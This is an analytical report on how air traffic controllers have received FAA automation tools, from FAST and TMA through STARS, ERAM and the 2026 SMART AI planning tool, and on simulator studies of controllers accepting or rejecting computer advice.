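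In the busiest part of the late-morning rush, landings rose from 108 to 118 an hour under instrument flight rules, which apply in poor visibility, and from 116 to 132 under visual rules. Davis, Sanford and colleagues (1997), in *Operational Test Results of the Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool*, summarised the results as throughput gains of more than 13%, the larger of the two increases. The airport's traffic coordinator routinely agreed to take more arrivals while FAST was running. Isaacson and colleagues reasonably read this as a sign that controllers could handle the extra arrivals, but it also means that the use of FAST coincided with a larger supply of aircraft.

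Controllers followed about 95% to 97% of the runway advice, which Isaacson and colleagues took as a sign of trust. But if the count includes aircraft that FAST left on their usual runway, following some of that advice required no change from the controllers.

Controllers rated their workload about the same even though they landed more aircraft. This was good for the airport, but controllers benefited less than they had in the simulations. Passive FAST lacked the speed and turn advisories, so the team's cautious choice may have removed much of what would have made the controllers' work easier.

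The controllers also reported that they needed no more coordination than usual, but observers found that they discussed runway assignments about 8.6 times per rush with FAST, compared with 2.5 times without it. They also talked more about the landing order with FAST, but asked to take an aircraft through a colleague's airspace about half as often. Lee and Sanford suggest that the extra talk came partly from the novelty of the test and might fade.

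The average acceptance rating was 7.82, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Lee and Sanford rounded this to 8, the lowest rating that counts as acceptable, while Isaacson and colleagues concluded that FAST still needed minor changes to become fully acceptable. If the ratings followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten were 7 or lower. All 166 ratings came from eleven people: the assessment team, by then eight controllers and a supervisor, and two substitutes the team had chosen. They had helped to shape FAST and write the scale's descriptions, and probably judged it more favourably than their colleagues would have.

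Even these controllers complained that FAST sometimes put aircraft in a sequence that would require one to overtake another, and the more often they thought the sequence was wrong, the lower they rated the tool. Lee and Sanford suspected that the controllers wanted perfect sequences and judged them by their own view of the traffic, while FAST took account of aircraft they were not watching. Lee and Sanford also point out that the controllers still followed the sequence advice closely. This could mean that the complaints were overstated, or that controllers in a test went along with sequences they would not have chosen.

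Most of the facility's controllers did not take part in the tests. Some of them blamed FAST for problems with their ordinary equipment, even when FAST was not running.

### Why the FAA stopped work

The FAA planned to install passive FAST at several more airports through Free Flight Phase 1, a programme launched in 1998 to put new tools into a few facilities quickly and measure the benefits. Six approach controls were to have the tool by 2002, including those serving Los Angeles, Atlanta and Chicago.

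In August 2001 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *National Airspace System* (2001) that the FAA had decided against installing FAST anywhere else in the programme's next phase. The report cited the difficulty of customising the tool for each facility, the need to design other automated systems to make it work, and cost. The FAA stopped all work on passive FAST in September. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001), published that December, blamed "serious technical problems" and found that the FAA and NASA had misjudged how mature the tool was.

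Customising FAST for other airports was the main source of cost and delay. The engineers had written its software for Dallas/Fort Worth, and every other airport had its own runways, restrictions and procedures. FAST also had to adjust quickly when an airport changed runways because of the wind or weather. Adapting it to Los Angeles was especially hard.

Cooperative design may have contributed to this. Dallas controllers supplied the rules that made FAST acceptable there, and Isaacson and colleagues had warned in 1997 that other places, such as Chicago and New York, might need more rules. To repeat the method, NASA and the FAA would have had to spend years with controllers at every site.

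The benefits had also shrunk. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the FAA credited FAST with about 2.5 more arrivals an hour, compared with 10 to 16 in the 1996 figures. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the tests behind the 1996 figures measured the peak of one daily rush, and the airport opened another arrival runway after those tests ended. But 2.5 was probably closer to what an airport could expect from everyday use.

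When the auditors visited, the facility was suppressing the landing order, which the auditors considered one of FAST's most important benefits. They attributed the suppression to "technical problems and controller concerns", and wrote that the sequencing function had become controversial with controllers. By the end of the year the controllers had stopped using FAST altogether. The FAA was considering a replacement that would suggest runways on a separate monitor but give no landing order. NASA was still developing the active version, and Isaacson and Robinson (2001), in *A Knowledge-Based Conflict Resolution Algorithm for Terminal Area Air Traffic Control Advisory*, were working on heading, speed and altitude advisories.

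### Did the controllers misjudge it?

*Free flight's fast slows down*, an article from the aviation news outlet AIN, reported controllers' complaint that FAST could not automatically cope with major route changes during thunderstorms. The tool had improved the flow in normal weather, and the FAA and NASA were reviewing changes to the software in response to the complaint.

This is consistent with the auditors' account. The Office of Inspector General noted that FAST and its related tools depended on accurate weather data and would perform better with improved forecasts. In August 2001, researchers were still writing papers on integrating weather information into such tools (Campbell, 2002). The 1996 ratings could not have settled the matter, because severe or unpredictable weather had limited when the researchers could run the tests, so controllers had approved of FAST mostly in conditions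 that suited it.

The controllers were also selective. The Dallas/Fort Worth facility suppressed the landing order, which even the friendly assessment team had doubted in 1996. A general dislike of automation would not explain why runway advice caused much less trouble. In Lee and See's terms, the controllers' trust had some specificity, since it varied with the function and, if AIN's report is right, with the weather.

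The same pattern has another possible explanation. Deciding the landing order is more central to an approach controller's skill than choosing a runway, so controllers who feared losing the interesting part of their job would also object to the sequence first. GAO also found that controllers trusted their own judgment more than some of the FAA's new technology, partly because earlier systems had gone badly. Engineers could test whether the distrust was justified by comparing FAST's sequences with the controllers' own on the same days, both stormy and clear. If FAST did as well as the controllers in both kinds of weather, their distrust was mistaken.

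The controllers were probably right about storms, given the available evidence. It is less clear that they were right about ordinary weather, because they had followed the tool's sequences in 1996 and landed more aircraft.

It is even harder to argue that the tool failed because controllers distrusted it. Controllers did have power over it. Their union's contract required the FAA to negotiate changes in technology, which the Office of Inspector General called, in effect, a "veto power", and the tool's benefits depended on almost everyone using it. But the union had signed a national agreement on FAST in May 2000, and the FAA had local agreements at three of the six sites. Controllers' opposition was not among the reasons GAO gave for leaving FAST out of the next phase, and the FAA would have had to rebuild the tool for Los Angeles even if every controller in Dallas had liked it.

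### The Traffic Management Advisor

The Traffic Management Advisor (TMA), a tool related to FAST, succeeded with less formal agreement. It gives each arriving aircraft a time to cross a fixed point near the edge of approach control's airspace, so that aircraft do not all reach the airport together. The en route controller decides how to meet that time. At the end of 2001, six en route centres were using TMA, although the FAA and the union had no national agreement on it.

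With TMA, many controllers had to start spacing arrivals by time instead of distance. Most centres kept aircraft in a line a set number of miles apart, which controllers could see on the display, unlike a time interval. One controller told GAO that TMA would be "a sell for the workforce". GAO reported that the first three centres to adopt TMA had accepted it easily because they had spaced traffic by time for 20 years. GAO expected more difficulty elsewhere.

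But at Minneapolis, one of those three, the Office of Inspector General found that controllers were still not comfortable with spacing aircraft by time after several years of doing it. To get the most from TMA, they needed to deliver aircraft within a minute of the assigned time, but they were only getting within three minutes.

Minneapolis still handled about three more take-offs and landings in each of its busiest half-hours with TMA than without it, an increase from 52.4 to 55.3 under visual rules. Only 0.7 of the extra movements were landings, which are the part TMA schedules, so TMA may not have caused the whole increase. At Fort Worth, where controllers were comfortable with the method, long-serving managers believed that TMA let the airport accept about six more aircraft in a peak rush. They had no clean before-and-after comparison, because TMA had been running continuously since the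 airspace around the airport was redesigned.

The experience at Minneapolis suggests that controllers can benefit from a tool before they are comfortable with it, though their discomfort may still reduce the benefit. The experience at Fort Worth suggests that familiarity with the method matters as much as any opinion of the software. Controllers who already managed traffic by time had to accept a better calculation, while those who managed it by distance also had to change their usual method.

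TMA's task was also easier. An en route controller has more time to correct a poor suggestion than an approach controller with aircraft converging a few miles from the runway. The Office of Inspector General judged TMA the more mature tool, and called approach control and airport towers difficult places to introduce change because there may be no backup to catch a single controller's error. The FAA planned to add four more centres between 2003 and 2005. It eventually installed TMA at all 20 en route centres in the contiguous United States, and later replaced it with Time Based Flow Management, a successor built on the same idea.

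## Other air traffic systems and how controllers received them

FAST's engineers consulted controllers early, but the tool still fell out of use. In three larger FAA programmes, most controllers gave their input late, and all three programmes ran over budget and years behind schedule. Two of those systems are nevertheless now in daily use across the United States.

### Replacing the controller's screen

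The Advanced Automation System was the centrepiece of a modernisation plan that the FAA drew up in the early 1980s. The FAA wanted it to replace the computers, software and workstations in en route centres, approach controls and towers, and IBM won the main contract in 1988. Controllers had no union to represent them during much of the early design work. In 1981 the government had dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, and their union lost its legal standing. A new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), gained recognition only in 1987.

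One of the hardest arguments was over flight strips, the printed slips of paper that showed each flight's route and altitude. Controllers wrote their instructions on the strips and moved them around in a rack to keep track of the traffic. The new system was to put the strips on a screen. Controllers wanted to be able to do there what they did with paper, and the FAA was slow to decide how far to meet their requests. By the time it decided, IBM's programmers had built other software on the existing design, which made every change expensive. Controllers whose requests were delayed or refused had less reason to help, and criticism of a display turned into opposition to the system.

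The FAA scaled back the programme in 1994. By then, GAO reported, the expected cost had tripled from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the system was likely to be at least eight years late. GAO blamed an overambitious plan, weak supervision of the contractor and the FAA's indecision about basic requirements. Controllers contributed only to the indecision. The FAA had also asked for a system that would be out of action for no more than about three seconds a year, which would have been very hard to build whether or not controllers wanted it.

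The surviving part was a simpler workstation for en route centres, the Display System Replacement, which let controllers keep their paper strips. All 20 centres in the contiguous United States had it by 2000.

For approach controls, the FAA ordered a separate system from Raytheon in 1996, the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS). To avoid another long development, it chose a commercial product it believed was nearly finished, and it left controllers little time to evaluate it. Controllers objected to the interface in 1997. Windows could open on top of aircraft and hide them. The old display had knobs that controllers could find by touch, but the new one used on-screen menus, so they had to look away from the traffic to change a setting. Habit may explain some of the attachment to knobs, but not the objection to hidden aircraft, which would be a fault in any radar display.

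The FAA had the interface redesigned. It first gave controllers in El Paso and Syracuse the new displays, still run by the old computers, and the full system followed in 2002. The original plan was to equip 172 facilities for $940 million. Federal auditors reported that by 2004 the FAA expected to spend $1.46 billion on the first 47. The redesign accounts for only part of the increase, because the product the FAA had thought was finished needed far more new software than it had assumed. STARS later became the standard system in US approach controls, including the large ones.

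En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) replaced the en route centres' main computer system, parts of which dated from the 1970s. Lockheed Martin developed it for about $2.1 billion, and the FAA planned to finish installing it by the end of 2010. The controllers' union had little part in the early work. In 2005 the FAA stopped using controllers as liaisons to its technology projects, and in 2006 it imposed working terms on controllers after contract talks failed.

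At the first sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, ERAM sometimes attached one aircraft's flight data to another aircraft, and handoffs between sectors failed. Controllers had to work around the faults while keeping traffic apart, and at times the centres went back to the old system. The Office of Inspector General criticised the schedule as overoptimistic and found that testing before the first installations had missed many of the problems. The FAA added about $330 million to the budget and nearly four years to the schedule.

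The FAA and the union signed a new contract in 2009, and controllers then joined the ERAM programme as technical representatives. They helped decide which faults Lockheed Martin should fix first and prepared colleagues at the next centres to switch over. The last centre switched over in March 2015. Union leaders have presented this as proof that the FAA should have included controllers from the start. They have an interest in that reading, but controllers testing the software in realistic traffic would very likely have noticed a fault as visible as data on the wrong aircraft.

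None of these three systems was mainly an advisory tool. Controllers need a radar display to work radar traffic, so once a facility had switched to STARS or ERAM, individual controllers had little choice about using it. As a group, they could still influence when the facility switched and what the software was like by then. The claim that operators will not use a tool they do not accept fits such systems poorly, unless "accept" means only that the union and the facility agree on a date for the switch.

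### Tools that controllers could leave alone

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) is a better test because part of it was optional. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, developed it as a conflict probe, a program that compares the planned paths of aircraft to find pairs that may come too close. It predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, compared with only a couple of minutes for conflict alert.

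The tool is named for its second function, evaluating pilots' requests. If a pilot asks for a more direct route, the radar associate can enter it as a trial, see whether it would conflict with other traffic, and discard it if it would. Without the tool, the associate would have to work this out from the display and the strips, and a busy team might simply refuse.

In the 1990s, controllers at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres used prototypes of the tool on live traffic while MITRE revised it. The FAA included the tool in Free Flight Phase 1, which was also meant to spread FAST, and had it in all 20 centres by the end of 2006. The agency later built the same functions into ERAM.

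URET also showed controllers a list of flights on a screen, which replaced most of the paper strips. The FAA got rid of strips in the en route centres with much less conflict than the Advanced Automation System had caused. One reason may be that controllers could try the list in live traffic before their centre committed to it, and go back to paper if it failed. URET could also be introduced without a new computer and workstation at the same time.

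URET's success is hard to interpret because the tool combines the list with the conflict probe. A controller who needs the list has the tool open all shift, even if he or she never looks at the probe. A centre could report that every sector used URET even if half its controllers ignored the predicted conflicts and valued the tool because nobody had to print, stuff and move strips. To find out whether controllers accepted the probe, the FAA would have to count how often they acted on a predicted conflict before they would otherwise have noticed it.

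By contrast, Time Based Flow Management, the successor to the Traffic Management Advisor, was widely installed, but many facilities did not use it. It assigns crossing times, as its predecessor did. When an aircraft still on the ground has to join a line of traffic bound for a busy airport, it can also find a gap in the line and give the tower controller a release time that fits.

In 2015 federal auditors found that facilities were underusing the tool because they lacked training and support. This matters for the theory that trust decides use, since a controller who has never learned how to meet a crossing time may not use the tool, even with no opinion about its reliability. A questionnaire might still record low trust. The remedy is also different, as these facilities might have benefited from an instructor but would not have gained much from better software.

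Disuse of this kind of tool also spreads. If one centre doesn't use it and delivers aircraft three minutes early, the next has to slow them down, and its controllers see a schedule that does not work. They may reasonably conclude that spacing aircraft by distance is less trouble. Their distrust would then result from the first centre's disuse, even if both centres had the same software.

### Why the histories do not settle the matter

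Union leaders and many engineers conclude that early consultation makes a system succeed. The programmes fit that conclusion only loosely, and software quality varied along with consultation.

| System | When most controllers had a say | Early software | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System | After much of the design work | Late and incomplete | Cut back in 1994 |
| STARS | After the FAA had chosen the product | Far from finished | Standard in approach controls |
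| ERAM | Mostly after the first sites were in trouble | Serious faults in live traffic | In all 20 centres since 2015 |
| URET | During field trials | Usable prototypes | In all 20 centres by 2006, later part of ERAM |
| FAST | During development | Worked in Dallas, hard to adapt elsewhere | Abandoned in 2001 |

In the first three rows, late consultation coincided with poor software. Leaving controllers out may have caused the faults, since nobody caught them in time. But a programme with an impossible schedule is likely both to skip consultation and to deliver bad software, and in that case consulting controllers earlier would have achieved little without more time to act on their feedback. Distrust also coincided with the faults. Controllers at Salt Lake City had good reason to doubt ERAM, so their doubts are weak evidence of how controllers would have received a system that worked.

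There was also no comparison group of similar facilities that got the same software without the consultation. ERAM came closest to providing one, because the FAA installed it at one centre after another, but the later centres received better software, more experienced trainers and more union involvement all at once. The FAA could have separated these causes by giving all twenty centres the same finished version, with controller-led preparation at ten chosen at random and ordinary training at the other ten. It had no reason to run such an experiment in the middle of a late programme, and controllers would probably have objected to being assigned the ordinary training.

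The record also overrepresents troubled programmes, because auditors investigate those that are late or expensive. They also write knowing that something has gone wrong. Few reports cover tools that controllers accepted readily, whether or not those controllers were consulted. The histories can still rule out some strong claims. FAST shows that early consultation does not guarantee use, and STARS and ERAM show that a system can recover from a hostile reception.

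### SMART and who may refuse its advice

The FAA's newest case involves artificial intelligence, and its users are mostly different from those in the earlier cases. On 21 September 2026 the agency began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main Washington-area airports. The company Air Space Intelligence is developing SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the award in June, the contract also covers new software for the national command centre, and SMART is an enhancement to that software.

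SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where traffic demand will exceed the capacity of an airport or a block of airspace. It then recommends other routes or times. In its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls it a "planning layer" alongside existing systems and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

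Suppose forecasters expect thunderstorms to close one of two routes out of Washington at 4 pm. A radar controller would deal with the storm as aircraft approached it. SMART might predict at noon that the remaining route will be overloaded and suggest rerouting some flights before they leave the gate. A traffic manager handles that kind of problem, balancing the number of flights against the capacity of airports and sectors, and does not separate aircraft.

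A recommendation goes through several people before it affects a flight. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes the route:

1. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
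3. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act on them.

Radar controllers are the last to receive the alternative routes. According to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, the routes reach them through the FAA's existing channels. A controller may therefore handle a rerouted flight without knowing that software proposed the route. Controllers can still turn the aircraft to keep it separated from others, as with any flight, but using that authority does not show what they think of SMART.

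Before the launch, officials said that controllers could "choose to heed or ignore" the recommendations, according to the New York Times report cited in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026). By November, however, the FAA was leaving the decision to local management. This matters when managers and controllers disagree. If a facility manager accepts a plan that sends 20 extra flights through a sector in an hour, the controllers there can ask for fewer, but their manager has already decided to follow the computer's advice.

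This is a low level of automation on the National Research Council's ten-level scale, because people decide whether to follow the software's suggestions. It also has more human checks than FAST did. But several checks are not necessarily stronger than one, because the specialists in Washington may assume that local managers will catch a bad plan, while local managers may assume that the specialists already have.

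### The first seven weeks

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, and that on average each took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. Those savings add up to 30 hours of flying time and a little over 14,000 gallons. The tool had launched 50 days earlier, so it helped reroute fewer than four flights a day on average.

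The savings must be estimates, since nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its old route that day. They also cover only flights that people agreed to reroute. If managers turned down the weaker suggestions, the average reflects both SMART's recommendations and human review, and the recommendations alone could be much worse.

These figures do not give an acceptance rate, because they count reroutes but not SMART's recommendations. People accepted 90% of its proposals if it made 200, but only 9% if it made 2,000. A published rate would also have to specify whose acceptance it measures. For example, the software might produce 1,000 suggestions, of which the Washington specialists forward 400, the command centre passes on 300 and local managers adopt 270. The local managers' acceptance rate would be 90%, but only 27% of the original suggestions would have been adopted.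 An agency could truthfully report either figure, although they would give opposite impressions of the tool.

Even a properly defined rate would measure local managers' willingness to accept recommendations under some pressure. The managers work for the agency that is promoting SMART, and the command centre has already endorsed the recommendations they receive. A manager who refuses may have to explain why to more senior people, whereas an approach controller at Dallas could simply ignore FAST's landing order and land the aircraft.

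Raw Story reported before the launch that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had promised 90 days of testing before any wider rollout. Counted from 21 September, that period would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion 40 days earlier, although Willis had described a plan to reach the whole country by 2028. The agency may have decided that the early results were good enough. But 180 flights in one region in early autumn could not have shown how SMART performs in winter storms, or in the summer thunderstorms that gave FAST trouble.

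### Lawmakers, the union and the airlines

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) on the day of the launch. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. Some must have remained, because a week later he helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART.

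More than two dozen lawmakers signed the letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) also helped lead. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". They asked what training staff had received, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and what results would make the 90-day evaluation a success. They also asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it, and whether the FAA logs acceptances and overrides. With such a log, the FAA could calculate how often local leaders accept recommendations and how often controllers and specialists override them.

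In their letter, the lawmakers also asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. A White House budget office memorandum puts AI in traffic control systems in that class, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators. The department could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, but a plan that overloads a sector makes the controller's work harder, which is what worried the lawmakers.

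Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy publicly replied that the tool was essentially "dumb AI" and insisted that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). The department planned to use it first to reschedule flights cancelled for bad weather, where a poor suggestion would probably delay passengers but leave aircraft safely on the ground. However, Duffy's reassurance depends on people rejecting bad recommendations, and the lawmakers' letter cited research showing that people, particularly overworked ones, tend to follow automated recommendations too readily. The lawmakers noted that the country is already short of controllers.

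When the FAA expanded SMART in November, its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, as Pope and Ryan (2026) pointed out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

NATCA's public position has changed more than the lawmakers'. In April its president, Nick Daniels, said the union had been a "partner" on SMART and welcomed the idea of planning traffic before the day begins. Flying's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "we should remain skeptics until it's actually in our hands". By November the union was saying the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

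Both statements may be accurate. In April the FAA had not yet chosen a supplier, so a partnership could have meant discussions about what such a tool should do. At the time, Duffy was talking about having the software ready in two and a half years, with time to develop it, debug it and train people. The FAA began using it five months later. A union that expected years of joint work could reasonably feel shut out by that schedule, even if it still liked the idea.

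NATCA told a Senate committee that it represents not only radar controllers but also traffic management coordinators and specialists, whose work is closest to what SMART does. If the FAA did bypass the union, it bypassed the representatives of many of the people best placed to judge SMART's recommendations. But the union's reported objection is about the process, so it may not reflect what the tool's users think of the advice. A traffic specialist could share the objection and still find SMART helpful.

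Airlines were more positive about the programme at first. In the FAA's June announcement, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward" and said that carriers were coordinating closely with the agency. But Raw Story reported that after about three months of near-weekly meetings, airlines still did not know whether controllers would use the tool, or whether airlines themselves had to train staff or could opt out. They feared that the FAA would cancel and reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. They became less alarmed when officials told them that the first use would be limited.

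The airlines worried mostly about what SMART would do to their schedules, and more accurate predictions would not remove that worry. A reroute can relieve a crowded sector and still make one airline's passengers miss their connections. That airline then has a reason to resist the recommendation even if it trusts the forecast completely.

SMART could have produced better evidence than the older programmes did. If the FAA had added a few centres at a time in random order, it could have compared delays and sector overloads at centres with and without the tool on days with similar weather. It could have varied the amount of training in the same way. Extending SMART to every centre in November leaves no centres without the tool for comparison.

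## Controlled experiments

Experimenters can make the comparison that SMART's expansion ruled out, because they decide who gets which advice. But controllers are few and busy, so most of these experiments test fewer than 40 of them in a simulator for a few hours or days.

### Controllers and their own solutions

An air traffic controller can usually keep two crossing aircraft apart in several safe ways, such as turning one behind the other, turning it in front, or turning both a little. A controller who would have turned one aircraft may reject a computer's safe suggestion to turn the other. In a European project called MUFASA, researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners tested whether acceptance depends on strategic conformance, their term for the match between a tool's apparent way of solving a problem and the operator's own.

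They needed advice that matched each controller's style, and they got it from the controllers themselves. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the procedure:

1. Sixteen experienced controllers worked simulated traffic without any suggestions. Each met the same conflict four times without knowing it.
2. The researchers studied each controller's solutions and scripted them as suggestions from a computer.
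3. In a later simulation, the controllers met the conflict again, this time with a suggestion. Sometimes it was the controller's own solution, and sometimes it was a colleague's, which was safe but took a contrasting approach.
4. The controllers, who believed that a computer had produced all the suggestions, accepted or rejected each one and rated how far they agreed with it. The researchers also measured how quickly they responded.

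The researchers repeated the comparison in simple and complex traffic. They also varied whether the computer waited for approval or acted unless the controller vetoed the action.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that controllers accepted suggestions more often, agreed with them more and answered them faster when the suggestions matched their own strategies than when they came from colleagues' solutions. Trust in the tool can hardly explain the difference, since the controllers thought both kinds of suggestion came from the same computer. Safety cannot explain it either, because the colleagues' solutions also worked.

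But the controllers also rejected many of their own solutions. According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, they turned down 61 of 256 (23.8%), or about four each. If that is typical, controllers would reject about a quarter of the suggestions from a tool that copied them perfectly. So a control centre whose staff rejected one suggestion in four could not conclude from that figure alone that the software was poor.

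However, the researchers later described the 256 as a mix of exact replays and averages of a controller's several solutions. A controller who turned an aircraft 20 degrees on two occasions and 40 degrees on two others might not recognise the average, a 30-degree turn, as their own.

### Why they rejected themselves

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons separately in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The 14 Swedish participants included five experienced controllers and nine trainees. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from day to day, they might be biased against advice from a machine, or they might not have understood the display.

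To measure consistency, the researchers gave all 14 participants the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. In it, two aircraft were flying toward each other on paths that crossed at a right angle. How consistent the participants were depended on how broadly the researchers defined a solution. Seven participants consistently turned an aircraft so that it passed behind the other, four consistently turned it to pass in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Most participants therefore had a strategy but varied its details, so an exact replay of a participant's own instruction could look wrong to that person two weeks later.

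Participants also described their own habits inaccurately. Seven had consistently solved the conflict by sending aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, none of them chose that arrangement and four chose the reverse. A personalised tool based on interviews could easily fail to match how its users actually solve conflicts.

Researchers tested whether the five experienced controllers were biased for or against automation by telling them in some sessions that a controller had made the suggestions and in others that automation had. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so their decisions could not reveal a bias in either direction. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and noticeably closer to their own, although the solutions were identical under both labels. Two participants said they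 had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

The instructions may explain this near-total acceptance. The researchers had told participants that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. This guarantee, which controllers don't have at work, removed most of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary.

The trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were free of conflict at the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller version showed this for all its possible speeds. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a suggestion much easier to understand. It had no effect on how many suggestions they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

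Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations. Westin and colleagues thought it could account for the rejected replays, but they did not show that it did. A direct test would check whether the least consistent controllers also reject their own solutions most often.

### Matching the controller or explaining the advice

The later MAHALO project (2022) studied whether a computer could produce matching advice itself, and whether explaining the advice would make matching less important. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse the results for 32.

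Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, each saw two of those conflicts again, nine times each, with three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. Optimised advice came from a program that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little detour and did not account for controllers' preferences. The display gave one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the suggested heading, the line plus a diagram of the conflict-free headings, or both plus text that included the computer's target gap.

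Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers based the personalized advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. MAHALO therefore tested how controllers respond to personalized advice but did not show that a machine can learn to give it.

The results differed between countries and between conflicts.

| Simulation | Gap the optimised advice aimed for | Advice controllers agreed with most |
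|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Controllers could adjust a suggestion before accepting it, and their adjustments show the same reversal. In Italy's conflict A, they changed the gap by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden's conflict A, the average change was 2.02 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice.

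The size of the gap between aircraft probably explains much of this. The legal minimum was 5 nautical miles. The Italian version of the optimised advice came early and called for a small turn that left a modest margin. The Swedish version came later and left about twice the minimum. In Sweden's conflict B, controllers generally reduced that gap. They may have been right to, since a wider gap than necessary takes up airspace. The advice was optimised only for the goals the program's designers set, using the options they gave it.

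Explanations did not raise acceptance overall; if anything, acceptance was slightly lower with them. Explanations do seem to have helped controllers whose usual gap was close to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In Italy's conflict B, when the text stated the target gap, the typical controller in that half of the group left it unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. An explanation let controllers see exactly what they disagreed with. Westin and colleagues concluded that designers should explain advice so that controllers can judge it, whether or not they agree with it.

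This pattern is tentative. The researchers compared the two halves on seven measures in each of twelve conditions. About four of these 84 comparisons would pass the usual statistical test by chance. Eleven passed, and ten of those favoured the controllers whose usual gap was closer to the computer's. The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable is even less certain, because the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one of their two conflicts.

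### Aids that are sometimes wrong

The suggestions in MUFASA and MAHALO were meant to work every time. The FAA's experiments are closer to everyday use, where some advice is wrong.

In an early experiment, *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002), sixteen controllers worked with paper flight strips, electronic strips that marked conflicts, or a full conflict probe and trial planning. Trust was higher with more automation and lower in heavier traffic. But more automation also tended to reduce controllers' awareness of the traffic and increase their workload, effects that a survey of trust alone would not have measured.

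In a later experiment, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out how unreliable a conflict probe could be before controllers stopped accepting it. They planned to test several levels of reliability, but an error in the simulator's setup kept the settings the same. The eight controllers therefore used a probe less reliable than the one they had at work, and they still accepted it. They corrected poor altitude instructions in less than half the time when the probe's alerts appeared on the radar controller's own screen. When the alerts appeared only on the radar associate's screen beside it, the controllers, who were working alone, ignored them.

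Unwanted alerts annoyed the controllers more than unreliability did. An older version of the software also displayed yellow alerts for aircraft that might pass close to each other but were not on course to lose separation, and one controller said these made the probe "totally useless". When the software showed only red alerts, for predicted losses of separation, no controller reported nuisance alerts. But controllers then worried about pairs that would pass just outside the limit. One saw two aircraft due to pass about 6 nautical miles apart and thought the lack of a red alert was a mistake, although the probe had correctly shown a yellow one on the other screen. The controllers disagreed about how close a pair should pass before the probe warns them, with answers ranging from 5.5 to 8 nautical miles.

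Observers also thought that controllers with alerts on their own screens were slightly less aware of the traffic, because they reacted to alerts instead of looking for conflicts. In a possible case of misuse, one controller turned an aircraft around restricted airspace and into the path of another, then remarked that the probe had given no alert. In a possible case of disuse in the same simulation, a controller who saw little use in the probe descended one aircraft toward another while an alert about the pair went unnoticed on the second screen.

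The eight controllers belonged to the national team that helped shape the en route system, so they knew conflict probes unusually well. This may have made them quicker to find faults, but also better at working around them.

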